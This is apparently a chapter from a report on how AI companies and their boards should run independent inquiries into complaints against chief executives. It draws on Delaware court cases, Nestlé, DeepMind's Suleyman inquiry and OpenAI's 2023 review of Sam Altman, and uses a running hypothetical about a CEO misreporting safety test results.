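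Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that success depends on whether individual auditors are good enough to spot a bad practice. Finding auditors with enough expertise is a real problem at AI companies. An auditor could easily see that the slides reported 99.5% and the first test record showed 96%. But working out whether the filter made the second run meaningless takes someone who knows how such tests are done, and most of those people are on the safety team. Auditors also follow a plan, and one who reviews launches twice a year will probably arrive after the model is out.

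A large AI company should therefore combine the second and third designs. The safety team would report its findings to the committee, and the auditors would check whether the committee had received the full results. If a complaint accused the chief executive, both groups would give evidence to an outside investigator and a technical expert whom the directors choose.

### What safety staff lose by moving away

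The main argument against this is that safety staff will lose information and influence if they are more distant from management. They learn much of what they know by working beside the people who train the models. They hear over lunch that a training run behaved oddly, and they can suggest a fix the same afternoon. If researchers see them as the board's informants, they will stop telling them such things, and the safety team will find out about a problem only when the model is ready to ship. Chen's case for the July reorganization rests on a similar concern about safety work coming too late.

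Balesni's experience supports the argument up to a point. Inside OpenAI, he could post Greenblatt's proposal in a channel the chief scientist read and discuss his own proposal with a senior executive, but he was out of the company two months later. An auditor reading files would probably not have known about the debate.

Closeness also doesn't guarantee that managers will listen. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees had the information and access to management, and lacked only someone with the power to overrule the executives.

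The objection is strongest against moving the whole safety team out of management and under the board. It is much weaker against adding a second reporting line, because staff keep the same desks, meetings and access to training runs. The only change is that the chief executive can no longer dismiss them unilaterally. Some researchers may still become more guarded around colleagues who can speak privately to directors. The company can limit the harm by giving safety staff a written right to see test results and training records, so that they depend less on what colleagues tell them.

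## What makes an investigator independent

Directors who take a complaint away from the accused executive usually hire an outside law firm to investigate it, as OpenAI's directors did with WilmerHale and Nvidia's did with Wachtell, and describe the inquiry as independent. That description is incomplete unless they specify whom the firm is independent of. An investigator can be independent of the accused executive, the directors, the company as a whole or the government, but few are independent of all four.

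Suppose that in the failed-test case, the directors hire a law firm that has never dealt with the chief executive. The chief executive cannot pay or dismiss the firm, so it is independent of the person it is investigating. But it depends on the directors, and a thorough report would embarrass them too if they approved the model's release without asking to see the test records. An investigator from a state agency would not depend on the directors, but would answer to officials who might want a result before an election, or might not want to upset a company whose models the state uses.

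An investigator paid by the company can also favor the government. The SEC (2001) explained why it was acting against Gisela de Leon-Meredith, who had misstated a subsidiary's accounts, but not against the parent company. The parent's board had approved hiring an outside law firm, and four days later the company fired Meredith and two colleagues it blamed for poor supervision. It then gave the SEC its interview notes and transcripts. Nothing in the SEC's statement suggests that this inquiry was unfair, but a company hoping for the same leniency has a reason to find a culprit quickly, which could fairly worry an accused executive with a better defense than Meredith's.

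An investigator handling a complaint against a chief executive needs, at minimum, to be independent of that executive. Independence from the directors matters more when their own conduct is in question.

### Six tests

The table applies six tests of independence to an inquiry into the chief executive in the failed-test case.

| Test | An investigator who passes | An investigator who fails |
|---|---|---|
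| Who appoints the investigator? | Directors with no ties to the chief executive choose a law firm | The general counsel chooses a firm and the directors approve it |
| Who pays, and who can dismiss? | The committee has its own budget, and only the committee can end the work | The finance chief, who works for the chief executive, approves each bill |
| Who sets the scope? | The committee asks what the chief executive knew and said, and lets the firm follow new leads | Management limits the inquiry to whether the slides matched the dashboard |
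| What evidence can the investigator reach? | The firm copies the message logs itself and can interview anyone | The firm gets a folder of documents that the chief executive's staff picked out |
| What past or hoped-for business exists? | The firm has never worked for the company or the chief executive, and agrees not to for three years | The firm hopes to handle the company's share sale next spring |
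| Who receives the findings? | The independent directors get the full report first | The chief executive's office comments on a draft before the directors see it |

The SEC's 2001 statement includes many of the same questions. In deciding how much credit to give a company for investigating itself, the SEC asks whether outside directors oversaw the review, whether the investigators had worked for the company before, and whether management had hired the lawyers before. It also asks whether the scope of the review was limited and whether SEC staff promptly got the results. Its list does not mention work that the investigators hope to get.

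A good result on one test can't always make up for a bad one on another. A firm with no ties to anyone will still miss the decisive message if it never gets the logs. The company nearly always pays for the inquiry in the end, so the payment test depends on whether the accused executive, or one of their subordinates, can withhold the money.

How much past business affects a firm's independence usually depends on how large and how recent it was. A firm that did one small job for the company years ago is more independent than one that earns a tenth of its income there. The directors should ask for these figures before they choose a firm.

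### How Delaware courts examine committees

Delaware courts closely examine directors' independence in derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. If most of the directors cannot judge the claim impartially, the board can give the decision to a special litigation committee, which investigates and may then ask the court to end the suit.

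The leading case is *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1981. Quimbee's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* recounts that a shareholder, William Maldonado, sued ten of the company's officers and directors, including the entire board. The board then gained two new outside directors and appointed them as the committee to judge the claims, so the accused had chosen the people who would judge them. The committee recommended ending the suit.

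The court allowed companies to use such committees but set a two-step test, which *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al* (McCormick, 2026) restates. First, the committee must prove that its members were independent, acted in good faith, and had reasonable grounds for their conclusions after a reasonable investigation. If a real factual dispute remains about any of these points, the committee loses. If it passes, the judge can go on to the second step and use the court's own business judgment to decide whether the suit should end.

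Whether a court treats directors as independent can depend on who has the burden of proof. Delaware courts normally presume that directors are independent unless a shareholder shows otherwise. In November 2025 the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a stock option grant at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*, the shareholder alleged that the company's founder had outsized influence over the board, but gave too few specific facts to show that the directors could not think for themselves. A special litigation committee gets no such presumption, so doubts about its independence count against it. According to Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees*, some other states put the burden on the shareholder even when such a committee is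 involved.

### The Stanford professors

In January 2001 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the software company Oracle, sold shares for about $894 million. Three other directors sold shares that month. On March 1 Oracle announced that it had missed its forecasts, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders sued the four for insider trading, and the board appointed two Stanford professors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, as a special litigation committee.

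The Oracle committee would have passed most of the six tests. Its two members, both professors, had joined the board after the share sales and could decide what to do about the suit without the other directors' approval. They earned $250 an hour, less than they could get elsewhere, and offered to give up the pay if the court thought it compromised them. Their law firm had done only a modest amount of work for Oracle, about six years earlier. The firm interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report cleared the four directors.

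The judge refused to end the suit. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, found that the professors had too many ties to the accused through their university:

- Michael Boskin, one of the accused, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest.
- Donald Lucas, another of the accused, had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a foundation that had given it $11.7 million more. He had also donated $50,000 in stock to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request.
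- Ellison had discussed paying for a $170 million scholarship program at Stanford.

Lucas had also led the effort to recruit both professors to Oracle's board, with help from Boskin. The committee's report mentioned only a few of the Stanford connections, and the shareholders' lawyers found the rest by obtaining documents and questioning witnesses.

The committee replied that both professors had tenure, so neither the accused nor Stanford could punish them for an unwelcome finding. Strine accepted this but did not think it settled the matter. He gave the example of two rich brothers on the same board. Neither needs the other's money, but nobody sensible would let one investigate the other. People also care about friendship, loyalty and their standing among colleagues, and accusing a colleague of serious wrongdoing is harder than refusing him a favor.

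Strine doubted Grundfest's independence because Grundfest would find it hard to judge Boskin without thinking about their connections. Strine did not find that the professors had favored anybody or acted in bad faith, and he thought Grundfest might even have been tougher on his old teacher than a stranger would have been.

McCormick notes that the court later ruled for the accused directors on the merits, for reasons that largely matched the committee's own. So the professors had probably reached the right answer, but the court could not rely on it because of their ties. A chief executive who expects to be cleared therefore has good reason to want an investigator with no ties to either side.

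McCormick applied similar reasoning to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in January 2026. A shareholder had sued directors and officers, accusing them of using inside information to sell about $2.9 billion of stock when the company listed its shares in 2021. A committee of two directors reviewed roughly 60,000 documents, interviewed 21 witnesses and concluded that the suit had no merit. But one committee member, Gokul Rajaram, had invested at least 50 times since 2019 alongside Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, one of the accused. He also exchanged hundreds of emails with the firm during the investigation. The committee argued that Rajaram, who was worth about $400 million, did not need these deals. McCormick ruled that his ties, taken together, created an unacceptable risk of bias, although nobody questioned his good faith.

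She also limited what later courts can take from *Oracle*. Strine had remarked that anyone in Palo Alto would find it socially awkward to accuse Ellison. McCormick wrote that fear of awkwardness does not disqualify a committee member. Courts look instead for specific dealings between the people involved. Her limit is sensible, because otherwise almost no one in Silicon Valley could investigate a famous founder there.

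A special litigation committee can pass court review despite some flaws. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court approved a committee and held that a personal or professional tie to an accused director does not automatically create a conflict (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court analyzes SLC independence*, 2022). In a case about the energy company Baker Hughes, a committee passed the first step of review after a nine-month inquiry with 22 interviews, even though its only member had exchanged messages with a person under investigation. Dallum (2009) observes that courts rarely refuse a committee's request to end a suit.

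### From shareholder suits to misconduct inquiries

These cases all concern shareholder lawsuits and do not govern an ordinary inquiry into a complaint. Even in shareholder lawsuits, the *Zapata* test applies narrowly. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply it to a committee that had let a suit go ahead, according to the law firm Morris James.

In most misconduct inquiries, the committee doesn't have to prove anything to a judge. If the directors in the failed-test case clear the chief executive after a weak inquiry, the engineer has no motion to oppose and no right to question the investigators. There is also no equivalent to the second step of *Zapata*, because nobody who can overrule the directors reviews their decision afresh.

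Strine's reasoning about people applies much better. Directors who investigate their chief executive also have to decide whether to accuse a colleague, so the friendships and business ties that concern a court should concern them too. They can also voluntarily take on the burden of proof. To do so, each committee member and lawyer would list every tie to the accused before the inquiry starts, including shared investments, donations and former jobs, and someone outside the committee would check the list. The Oracle committee did not examine its ties closely enough, and Strine wrote that this undermined confidence in its work.

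*Zapata* also does not address the opposite danger, a committee that wants the executive gone. Courts apply its test when a committee tries to protect the accused by ending a suit. In a misconduct inquiry, the directors may instead be looking for a reason to dismiss a chief executive they already dislike. A director who wants the chief executive's job would have a conflict as serious as Grundfest's, so the disclosure list should cover rivalries as well as friendships.

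### Two inquiries at Nestlé

Outsiders can seldom compare internal and external inquiries into the same executive, but Nestlé's two inquiries into its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, allow a rough comparison. The internal inquiry cleared him after the first complaint in May 2025, and the inquiry with outside lawyers led to his dismissal that September.

More hotline reports and a letter to Nestle's chairman helped change the result, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Fox Business' *How the Nestle CEO's inappropriate relationship with a subordinate was uncovered*. Nestle's finance chief, Anna Manz, called the later inquiry a "second broader external investigation", according to Food Processing. The CEO, Freixe, left without an exit package, according to Fortune's *Nestle picks insider to replace CEO fired over affair* (2025).

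The outside lawyers may have found what the insiders had missed or hidden. But they also had a broader scope and new information from the later complaints, and a competent internal team with both might have reached the same finding. Nestlé says the board acted immediately and followed best practice throughout.

The second inquiry was not fully independent of the directors. Nestlé (2025) announced that its chairman, Paul Bulcke, had overseen it with Pablo Isla, the lead independent director, with support from outside counsel. Goswami reported that Bulcke, a former chief executive of the company, had played a large part in choosing Freixe the year before. The inquiry still found against Freixe, although that finding reflected badly on Bulcke's judgment.

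One case cannot show how often this happens. Nestlé's inquiries became public because the second contradicted the first and led to the departure of a famous company's chief executive. When an outside firm confirms an internal team's findings, companies usually don't announce it. A fair comparison would need many complaints that internal and outside investigators had both examined with the same evidence, and companies do not publish such data.

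### Can a law firm hired by the board be independent?

Critics of internal investigations often argue that a law firm cannot be independent of the board that hires it. The argument has four premises:

1. The board chooses the firm, pays it and can end its work.
2. The firm wants more business from this board and from others, and boards notice which firms cause trouble for directors.
3. The directors have a stake in the result, because they chose the chief executive and were supposed to supervise them.
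4. People judge less freely when they depend on someone who has a stake in the result.

The first premise is nearly always true. The second is plausible for most large firms, and the Coinbase case shows how complicated the business ties can be. The committee interviewed seven law firms and chose Wilson Sonsini, which disclosed that it already advised Andreessen Horowitz. During the inquiry, a separate team of lawyers at the firm represented Andreessen Horowitz in at least ten financing rounds, which raised more than $700 million. McCormick wrote that a committee's advisers must meet the same standard of independence as its members. She called the arrangement "suboptimal" but did not rule on whether it disqualified the firm, because she had already decided the case on Rajaram's ties.

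Directors differ in what they want an investigation to find. Those who chose the chief executive last year and praised the choice in public have a large stake in clearing that person. A board that has lost patience with its chief executive may want the opposite finding, and new directors may have no preference.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat are good evidence for the fourth premise, since they reported more truthfully when the plants they inspected did not pay them. But the plants had been paying for audits of themselves, whereas a board that hires a firm to investigate the chief executive is paying for an investigation of someone else. The comparison is therefore closest when the inquiry also examines the directors' conduct.

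The critics' premises therefore show only that a firm hired by the board is not independent of the board. The firm can still be independent of the chief executive if the directors are. In the failed-test case, such a firm could credibly establish whether the chief executive lied to the directors, but it would be a poor choice to decide whether the directors ignored earlier warnings about the chief executive.

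Defenders of law firms answer that a firm would not risk its reputation for one client. The Coinbase committee made this argument about its lawyers, led by Joseph Slights, a former Delaware judge who had ruled against prominent Silicon Valley figures. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen’s Big Law Ties May Haunt Coinbase Case* quotes the committee's complaint that the shareholder was insinuating the lawyers would "cast aside their ethical obligations and reputations". The shareholder did not challenge Slights's own independence, which suggests that a personal reputation gives some assurance of independence.

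However, reputation restrains a firm only if outsiders can tell good work from bad. Outsiders had a chance to judge the work in the Coinbase case because the shareholder's lawyers questioned Slights under oath, and in February 2026 McCormick ordered the committee to disclose the transcript (Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Told to Disclose Depositions From Insider Trading Case* (2026)). But most misconduct inquiries end with a secret report and a short statement. Only the directors see the firm's work, and some of them may value a lawyer who avoids awkward questions.

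An outside lawyer's professional duties protect the accuracy of the findings more than the choice of what to investigate. The lawyer owes loyalty to the client, which here is the board or its committee. If the committee asks only whether the chief executive lied at one meeting, the lawyer can answer honestly and leave five other meetings unexamined. The directors should therefore put the scope in writing and record every later change to it.

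The best argument for using a law firm is that nobody else can do the job. A regulator can demand documents only about matters within its powers, which may not include a chief executive's lie to the board. Journalists cannot read the company's messages. A law firm can start within days, and the directors can give it access to everything. This is a strong reason, but it does not make the firm independent or mean that the board has to control it completely.

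Directors could loosen that control by borrowing from the Gujarat experiment. When their own conduct is in question, they could ask a retired judge with no ties to the company to choose the firm and settle its scope. They could put the expected fee in a separate account at the start, and have a second firm recheck some of the interviews and searches. The judge might choose a firm that knows little about testing AI models, but the directors can solve this by letting the firm hire its own technical expert. A ban on future work for the company would put off some good candidates, which the directors should accept, at least when the report may have to cover their conduct.

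## Fair treatment of the accused and disclosure of the findings

An independent investigator can still treat an accused executive unfairly, for example by reaching a conclusion before hearing the executive's side. That could end an innocent person's career. It can also help an executive who did commit misconduct, such as lying to the board, because the executive can attack the careless inquiry instead of answering the evidence. In the United States a board can usually dismiss its chief executive without proving misconduct, so the executive's protection depends largely on the process the directors choose.

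### What the inquiry owes the accused executive

The accused executive needs notice of the allegations in enough detail to answer them. "You misled the board" is too vague. In the failed-test case, the notice should give the date of the meeting, what the chief executive told the directors, and the test record that appears to contradict it. The notice should go out after an outside firm has copied the records and well before the main interview. A guide to American practice on Mondaq suggests telling interviewees that they need not prepare. That advice is fine for the colleague who ran the tests, but unfair to the executive, who could lose their job over the answers.

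*The Basics of Handling Workplace Complaints* (National Law Review, 2021) lists California's recommended steps for a fair investigation, which include letting the accused explain their perspective. The explanation has to come early enough for the investigators to check it. If the chief executive says they were relying on the second run, the investigators need to find out when the chief executive received its result. They can't do that if they first hear of this defense the day before the report is due.

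The people who decide the complaint should not have made up their minds already. This is hard to ensure in the failed-test case, because the chief executive allegedly deceived the directors themselves. They witnessed the statement and may be angry about it, but they can't all step aside. A director who missed the meeting or joined the board later could lead the committee, and the outside investigator could make the factual findings.

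The directors also owe it to the executive to state the standard of proof, which is how certain they must be before they find an allegation true. They should choose the standard before they see the evidence, because otherwise they may pick whichever one gives the result they want.

### Two standards of proof

*HR Internal Investigations 2026*, by the lawyers Mesco, Ayers and colleagues (2026), states that private employers in the United States generally have no formal burden of proof in an internal investigation and need only reach a reasonable conclusion in good faith. Most employers ask whether it is more likely than not that the misconduct occurred. The US Department of Energy's *Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* defines this standard as a likelihood of more than 50%.

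"Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, though lower than the criminal one. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, a model instruction for federal juries, describes it as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that a claim is "highly probable".

Suppose that an hour before the board meeting, someone using the chief executive's account opened the message reporting the failed test. The chief executive's assistant also uses the account. Neither remembers opening the message, but they agree that the chief executive normally opens about 70% of such messages and the assistant opens the rest. With nothing else to go on, there is roughly a 70% chance that the chief executive read it. That meets the "more likely than not" standard, but probably not the "clear and convincing" standard. So, on the same evidence, the directors could find under the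 first standard that the chief executive knew of the failure, but not under the second.

Now suppose a colleague credibly recalls the chief executive mentioning "the 96%" on the way into the meeting. The investigator judges this remark four times as likely if the chief executive had read the message as if they had not. The odds that they had read it rise from 70:30 to 280:30, a probability of about 90%. That would probably satisfy the higher standard too, though the Ninth Circuit's instruction does not set a percentage.

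Real evidence rarely comes with numbers like these, and investigators shouldn't apply even the lower standard mechanically. A chapter in Chambers and Partners' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026) warns against treating that standard as "50+1%". The investigator must be genuinely satisfied by the quality and reliability of the evidence. A careful investigator might therefore look for more evidence instead of finding that the chief executive knew about the failure just because they open 70% of their messages.

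The case for the higher standard is that dismissal can ruin a career. Arbitration Matters (2017) describes a case in which an American labor arbitrator, A. Ray McCoy, required clear and convincing evidence because dismissal is the harshest penalty an employer has. He still upheld the dismissal.

Wrongly clearing a chief executive can also do great harm, because it leaves someone who lies about safety tests in charge of the next release. The accused may also have had more opportunity than anyone else to obscure the evidence. If a company judges its engineers on "more likely than not", requiring stronger proof against its leaders would favour them because of their rank. The directors should therefore normally use the "more likely than not" standard, but report how confident they are, so that readers can tell a finding that barely met the standard from one that nobody could seriously doubt.

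### Interim measures, from mildest to most severe

Interim measures are temporary steps that protect people and evidence during an inquiry. They do not require a finding.

| Measure | What the directors would do in the failed-test case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | Have an outside firm copy the message logs and test records | The copies contain company secrets |
| Changing the reporting line | Have the committee chair direct security and safety staff on anything related to the complaint | Staff have two bosses |
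| Restricting access | Bar the chief executive from the test records and from discussing the complaint with witnesses | Some decisions take longer |
| Leave | Appoint a deputy to run the company | The chief executive looks guilty and the company loses its leader |
| Removal | Appoint a new chief executive | The decision is very hard to undo |

Removing an executive during an inquiry hardly works as an interim measure. The board can reinstate the executive before announcing any findings, as OpenAI did with Sam Altman in 2023, but by then colleagues and investors have already drawn their conclusions. Directors who remove someone during an inquiry should say whether they have found misconduct or only lost confidence in that person.

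Leave separates the accused from witnesses more fully than the milder measures do. If an accused chief executive stays in charge, a security analyst who hands over logs still has to work with them every day, even if the committee chair directs the inquiry. During leave, someone else sets the analyst's work and pay. But leave does not end the conflict, because the analyst may expect the chief executive to return, and the deputy may be a close ally. The committee should therefore keep its veto over dismissing witnesses.

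Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes, tells employers not to suspend people automatically, but to gather basic facts first and look for an alternative, such as taking away part of the person's job or their access to one system. Suspension is appropriate only if the employer reasonably believes it would protect the investigation, the business, other staff or the person under investigation. The employer should keep the suspension as short as possible and make clear that it does not imply guilt.

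Colleagues may assume that a suspended executive is guilty. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that suspension can seriously affect a person's work and possibly their future career. Irwin Mitchell, another law firm, writes in *Acas publishes new guidance on staff suspensions* that reputations often suffer when an employer doesn't explain why a key person has suddenly disappeared. Suspension can also harm the company. An AI developer might lose investors or researchers who joined because of its founder, and an inexperienced deputy might approve a risky release.

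The directors should always preserve the evidence and change the reporting line. They should put the executive on leave only if there is a specific reason to think these steps will not be enough, such as the executive calling a witness to compare stories or trying to find out who complained.

The burden of interim measures should not fall on the complainant. When two people need to be separated, Acas advises employers not to move the one who complained unless that person agrees. A later case at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, separate from the Suleyman inquiry, shows the risk. Fortune (2022), citing the Financial Times, reported that an employee who had accused a researcher of sexual harassment was told to stay out of his building for her own safety and not to tell anyone about her complaint. Her manager, who didn't know about the complaint, kept pressing her to attend meetings there. DeepMind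 denied that it had left the researcher unrestricted and said it had told him as early as September 2019 not to contact her.

### Anonymous, mistaken and malicious complaints

An executive can't fully answer an anonymous complaint, because they can't point out that its author has a grudge or didn't witness the events. But the directors can't ignore a complaint just because it is anonymous. The California Civil Rights Department's *Harassment Prevention Guide for Employers* (2025) explains that employers must take reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment.

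A fair compromise is to use an anonymous complaint to find evidence, but never to base a finding on the complainant's word alone. If the complainant writes that the first run scored 96%, the investigator can check this against the test record without knowing who the complainant is. If the complainant claims to have heard the chief executive admit the lie, and nobody else heard it, the directors should disregard the claim unless the complainant agrees to speak to the investigator.

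A complaint can also be honest but mistaken. The engineer in the failed-test case may not have known that the company's rules allowed a second run. The company should not punish the engineer for that, but it should tell the chief executive plainly that the allegation was wrong. Saying only "We could not substantiate it" leaves the chief executive under suspicion, even though the evidence may have cleared them.

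A complaint is malicious if the complainant knew it was false. A bad motive alone doesn't make it malicious, because a rival who wants the chief executive's job may be right that the chief executive lied. The directors should therefore investigate the facts first and consider the complainant's honesty only if the complaint turns out to be wrong. A complainant accused of lying should also receive notice and a chance to answer. The executive named in the complaint should have no part in deciding whether the complainant lied.

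### Complaints drafted with AI

Another complication by 2026 was that chatbots had helped to write many complaints. Churm (2026), in *Grievances Written By A Bot*, reports that personnel teams in the technology industry increasingly receive formulaic, legalistic complaints that are much longer than the problem warrants. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, finds that many such documents contain few facts. One complaint ran to 1,000 pages and came with a user guide, according to an article on Chambers and Partners' site that cites the Financial Times.

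Nobody has measured how often AI plays a part in workplace complaints. Irwin Mitchell polled 200 British HR professionals for *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), and 60% suspected that AI had played a part in at least one complaint. The poll measures only suspicion, and the law firm advises on such disputes, but several firms describe the same pattern.

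AI can help people who can't afford a lawyer or are writing in a second language, but it can also make a guess look like a fact. The engineer might type that the slides showed "passed" and the test record showed 96%, and get back a letter accusing the chief executive of "knowingly and willfully" deceiving the board, even though the engineer doesn't know what the chief executive knew. Clarkslegal, another law firm, reports that some employees cannot explain what their own letters mean, and that the letters sometimes cite laws that do not apply.

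An article on Mondaq recommends separating what the complainant saw, what they inferred and what AI may have added. In the failed-test case, the investigator could go through the letter with the engineer one claim at a time, then give the chief executive a short list of the allegations the engineer stands behind. The article also advises investigators to find out when a witness wrote any notes and whether AI later reshaped them. The investigator should not give the complaint more weight because the letter is polished, or discount the test record because the letter contains an invented legal citation.

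An engineer at an AI company who drafts a complaint with the company's own chatbot may leave a copy in logs that the accused executive's staff can read. A complaint policy should warn employees about this.

### Privilege and the Upjohn warning

Legal privilege is the right to keep secret the communications between a lawyer and a client. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this privilege can protect conversations between a company's lawyers and its employees. But the privilege belongs to the company, as Chambers and Partners' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026) explains, so the company can give it up even if the employee objects.

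Lawyers therefore begin interviews with an Upjohn warning, which Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government* also calls the "Corporate Miranda Warning". In a sample from the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), the employee learns that the lawyer represents only the company and is gathering facts to give it legal advice. The lawyer also says that the company alone controls the privilege and may pass the conversation to government agencies without telling the employee.

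*Avoiding the Pitfalls of Internal Corporate Investigations* (2023), by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, stresses the risk to employees, whose incriminating statements may end up with prosecutors. Neuberger, Pamperin and Vernaglia (2024) acknowledge that the warning can reduce the employee's trust in the interviewer. A safety employee might well say less after hearing it. But an employee who mistakes the company's lawyer for their own may say things they later regret, so the warning is necessary. The accused executive should also hear it and have a separate lawyer.

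When the chief executive is accused, naming "the company" as the investigators' client is ambiguous, because the chief executive normally speaks for the company and might try to read the interview notes or block their release. The board should resolve in writing that the committee is the client and controls legal privilege for this inquiry.

Privilege covers what the engineer tells the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the engineer can still tell the Attorney General that the model failed. Investigators may ask witnesses to keep the interview confidential, but Mesco and colleagues warn that overly broad confidentiality rules can violate American labor law.

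Privilege also helps explain why some inquiries end with an oral report, as OpenAI's review of Sam Altman reportedly did. A company can lose privilege over a written report by sharing it, and shareholders who sue can then use its account of what went wrong. A written report can also leak. An oral briefing is quicker, and directors can question the investigators during it.

If findings are delivered only orally, directors will remember them differently, and those who join the board later will have nothing to read. Neither the accused nor a court can check the reasoning. Oral reporting also carries a legal risk. Mesco and colleagues call a prompt, neutral and well-documented investigation the main way for an employer to prove reasonable care in certain harassment cases, so a company that avoids written records may be giving up its best defense.

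### DeepMind's inquiry into Mustafa Suleyman

DeepMind's inquiry into its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman shows how little a company can disclose. In August 2019 Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had placed him on leave. Business Insider quoted the company as saying that the decision was mutual and that he was taking time out "after ten hectic years". Suleyman tweeted that he was taking a break to recharge. Neither he nor DeepMind mentioned complaints, so journalists looked for other explanations. Business Insider mentioned possible tension with Google, and Bloomberg's story, which Fortune (2019) carried, described the troubles of his health unit, whose hospital partner had illegally given it 1.6 million patient records.

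That December he became a vice president at Google, working on AI policy. The complaints became public in January 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after staff accused him of bullying. According to The Standard's *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, Google and DeepMind confirmed that they had looked into concerns about his management style "with the assistance of an external lawyer". They said that, as a result, he had undertaken professional development training and was not managing large teams. They declined to disclose the lawyer's conclusions.

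More allegations followed that August. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarizes an Insider report on years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. At least two incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each.

Suleyman told the Journal that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times not constructive, and he apologized unequivocally to those affected. In a January 2022 podcast, transcribed in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, he said, "I really screwed up." He said that a couple of colleagues had complained in about 2017 and 2018, that his expectations had been unreasonable, and that he had been working with a coach for several years. He admitted to harsh management, but his statements do not confirm every allegation in the press, and the lawyer's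 findings remain secret.

The measures may have been reasonable, since training and a job without large teams address the behavior Suleyman admitted, and a person who has apologized and changed should be able to work again. But nobody outside the companies can compare the measures with the findings. The joint statement also does not identify who made the decision. Suleyman had founded the company with a childhood friend, Demis Hassabis, who ran it. A friend that close should not judge such a case, and nothing published shows whether Hassabis made the decision.

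The secrecy did not fully protect Suleyman. In 2019 it led people to speculate about matters that may have been unrelated to his leave, and in 2021 the public learned the story from unnamed former colleagues rather than from a finding he could have answered.

### How much to publish

The directors should nearly always get a written report, because they need to know exactly what the investigators found and why. If the lawyers put the facts in one document and their legal advice in another, the company can share the facts with less risk of having to disclose the advice.

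Publishing the whole report is a much bigger step, but it does happen. *Investigation Report to the Prime Minister* (Tolley, 2023) set out an outside lawyer's findings on complaints against Britain's deputy prime minister, who had himself asked for an independent investigation. Voters have an interest in how a minister behaves. The public has a similar interest in whether the chief executive of an AI company lied about a dangerous model, but less interest in the details of a harassment complaint.

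Full publication can expose complainants and witnesses even if the company removes their names. In the failed-test case, only a few people saw the first result, and their colleagues would recognize them at once. Publishing a finding as fact when it is only 70% likely to be true could also wrongly destroy someone's reputation and lead to a defamation suit. Shareholders' lawyers would read the report too, and could use it against the company.

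Keeping the findings secret also does harm, because employees who know that something happened will assume a cover-up, and a secret report can't clear an innocent executive's name.

A published summary is usually the best compromise. It should state who appointed the investigators, what they examined, what they could not obtain, and the standard of proof and result for each main allegation. In the failed-test case, it might read: "The investigators found it more likely than not that the chief executive knew of the failed test. They did not find clear and convincing evidence of this." The accused should see the draft and be able to publish a short reply. The investigators should approve the wording, because a company could otherwise summarize a critical report in flattering terms.

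It would have been enough for DeepMind to announce in 2019 that an outside lawyer was examining complaints about Suleyman's management style, that he was on leave, and that the company had reached no conclusion. Even that would have embarrassed him, and a company might reasonably say nothing about a manager unknown to the public. But once the press has reported that a founder is on leave, any explanation the company gives should mention the complaints.

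## The review of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed four days later to take him back. A law firm then reviewed the episode for two new directors, who concluded in March 2024 that he was the right person to lead the company.

Much of what is now known about the complaint comes from a lawsuit rather than from that review. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. Several of the people who had dismissed Altman testified under oath. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so it made no finding on whether Altman had been honest.

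### How the complaint reached the directors

In late 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors. As a board member, Sutskever could talk to the independent directors without using a complaint channel.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision to dismiss Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's own account, given in October 2025. He said that after some discussion, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one criticizing Brockman.

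Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She worked for Altman, so he controlled the career of the main source of evidence against him.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. Keeping an early complaint from the accused is sensible, but a disappearing memo is poor evidence because a later investigator has to find someone who kept a copy. Although lawyers had copies in this case, the memo about Brockman was still in dispute in October 2025, when a judge upheld an order for Sutskever to produce it, according to MLex (2025).

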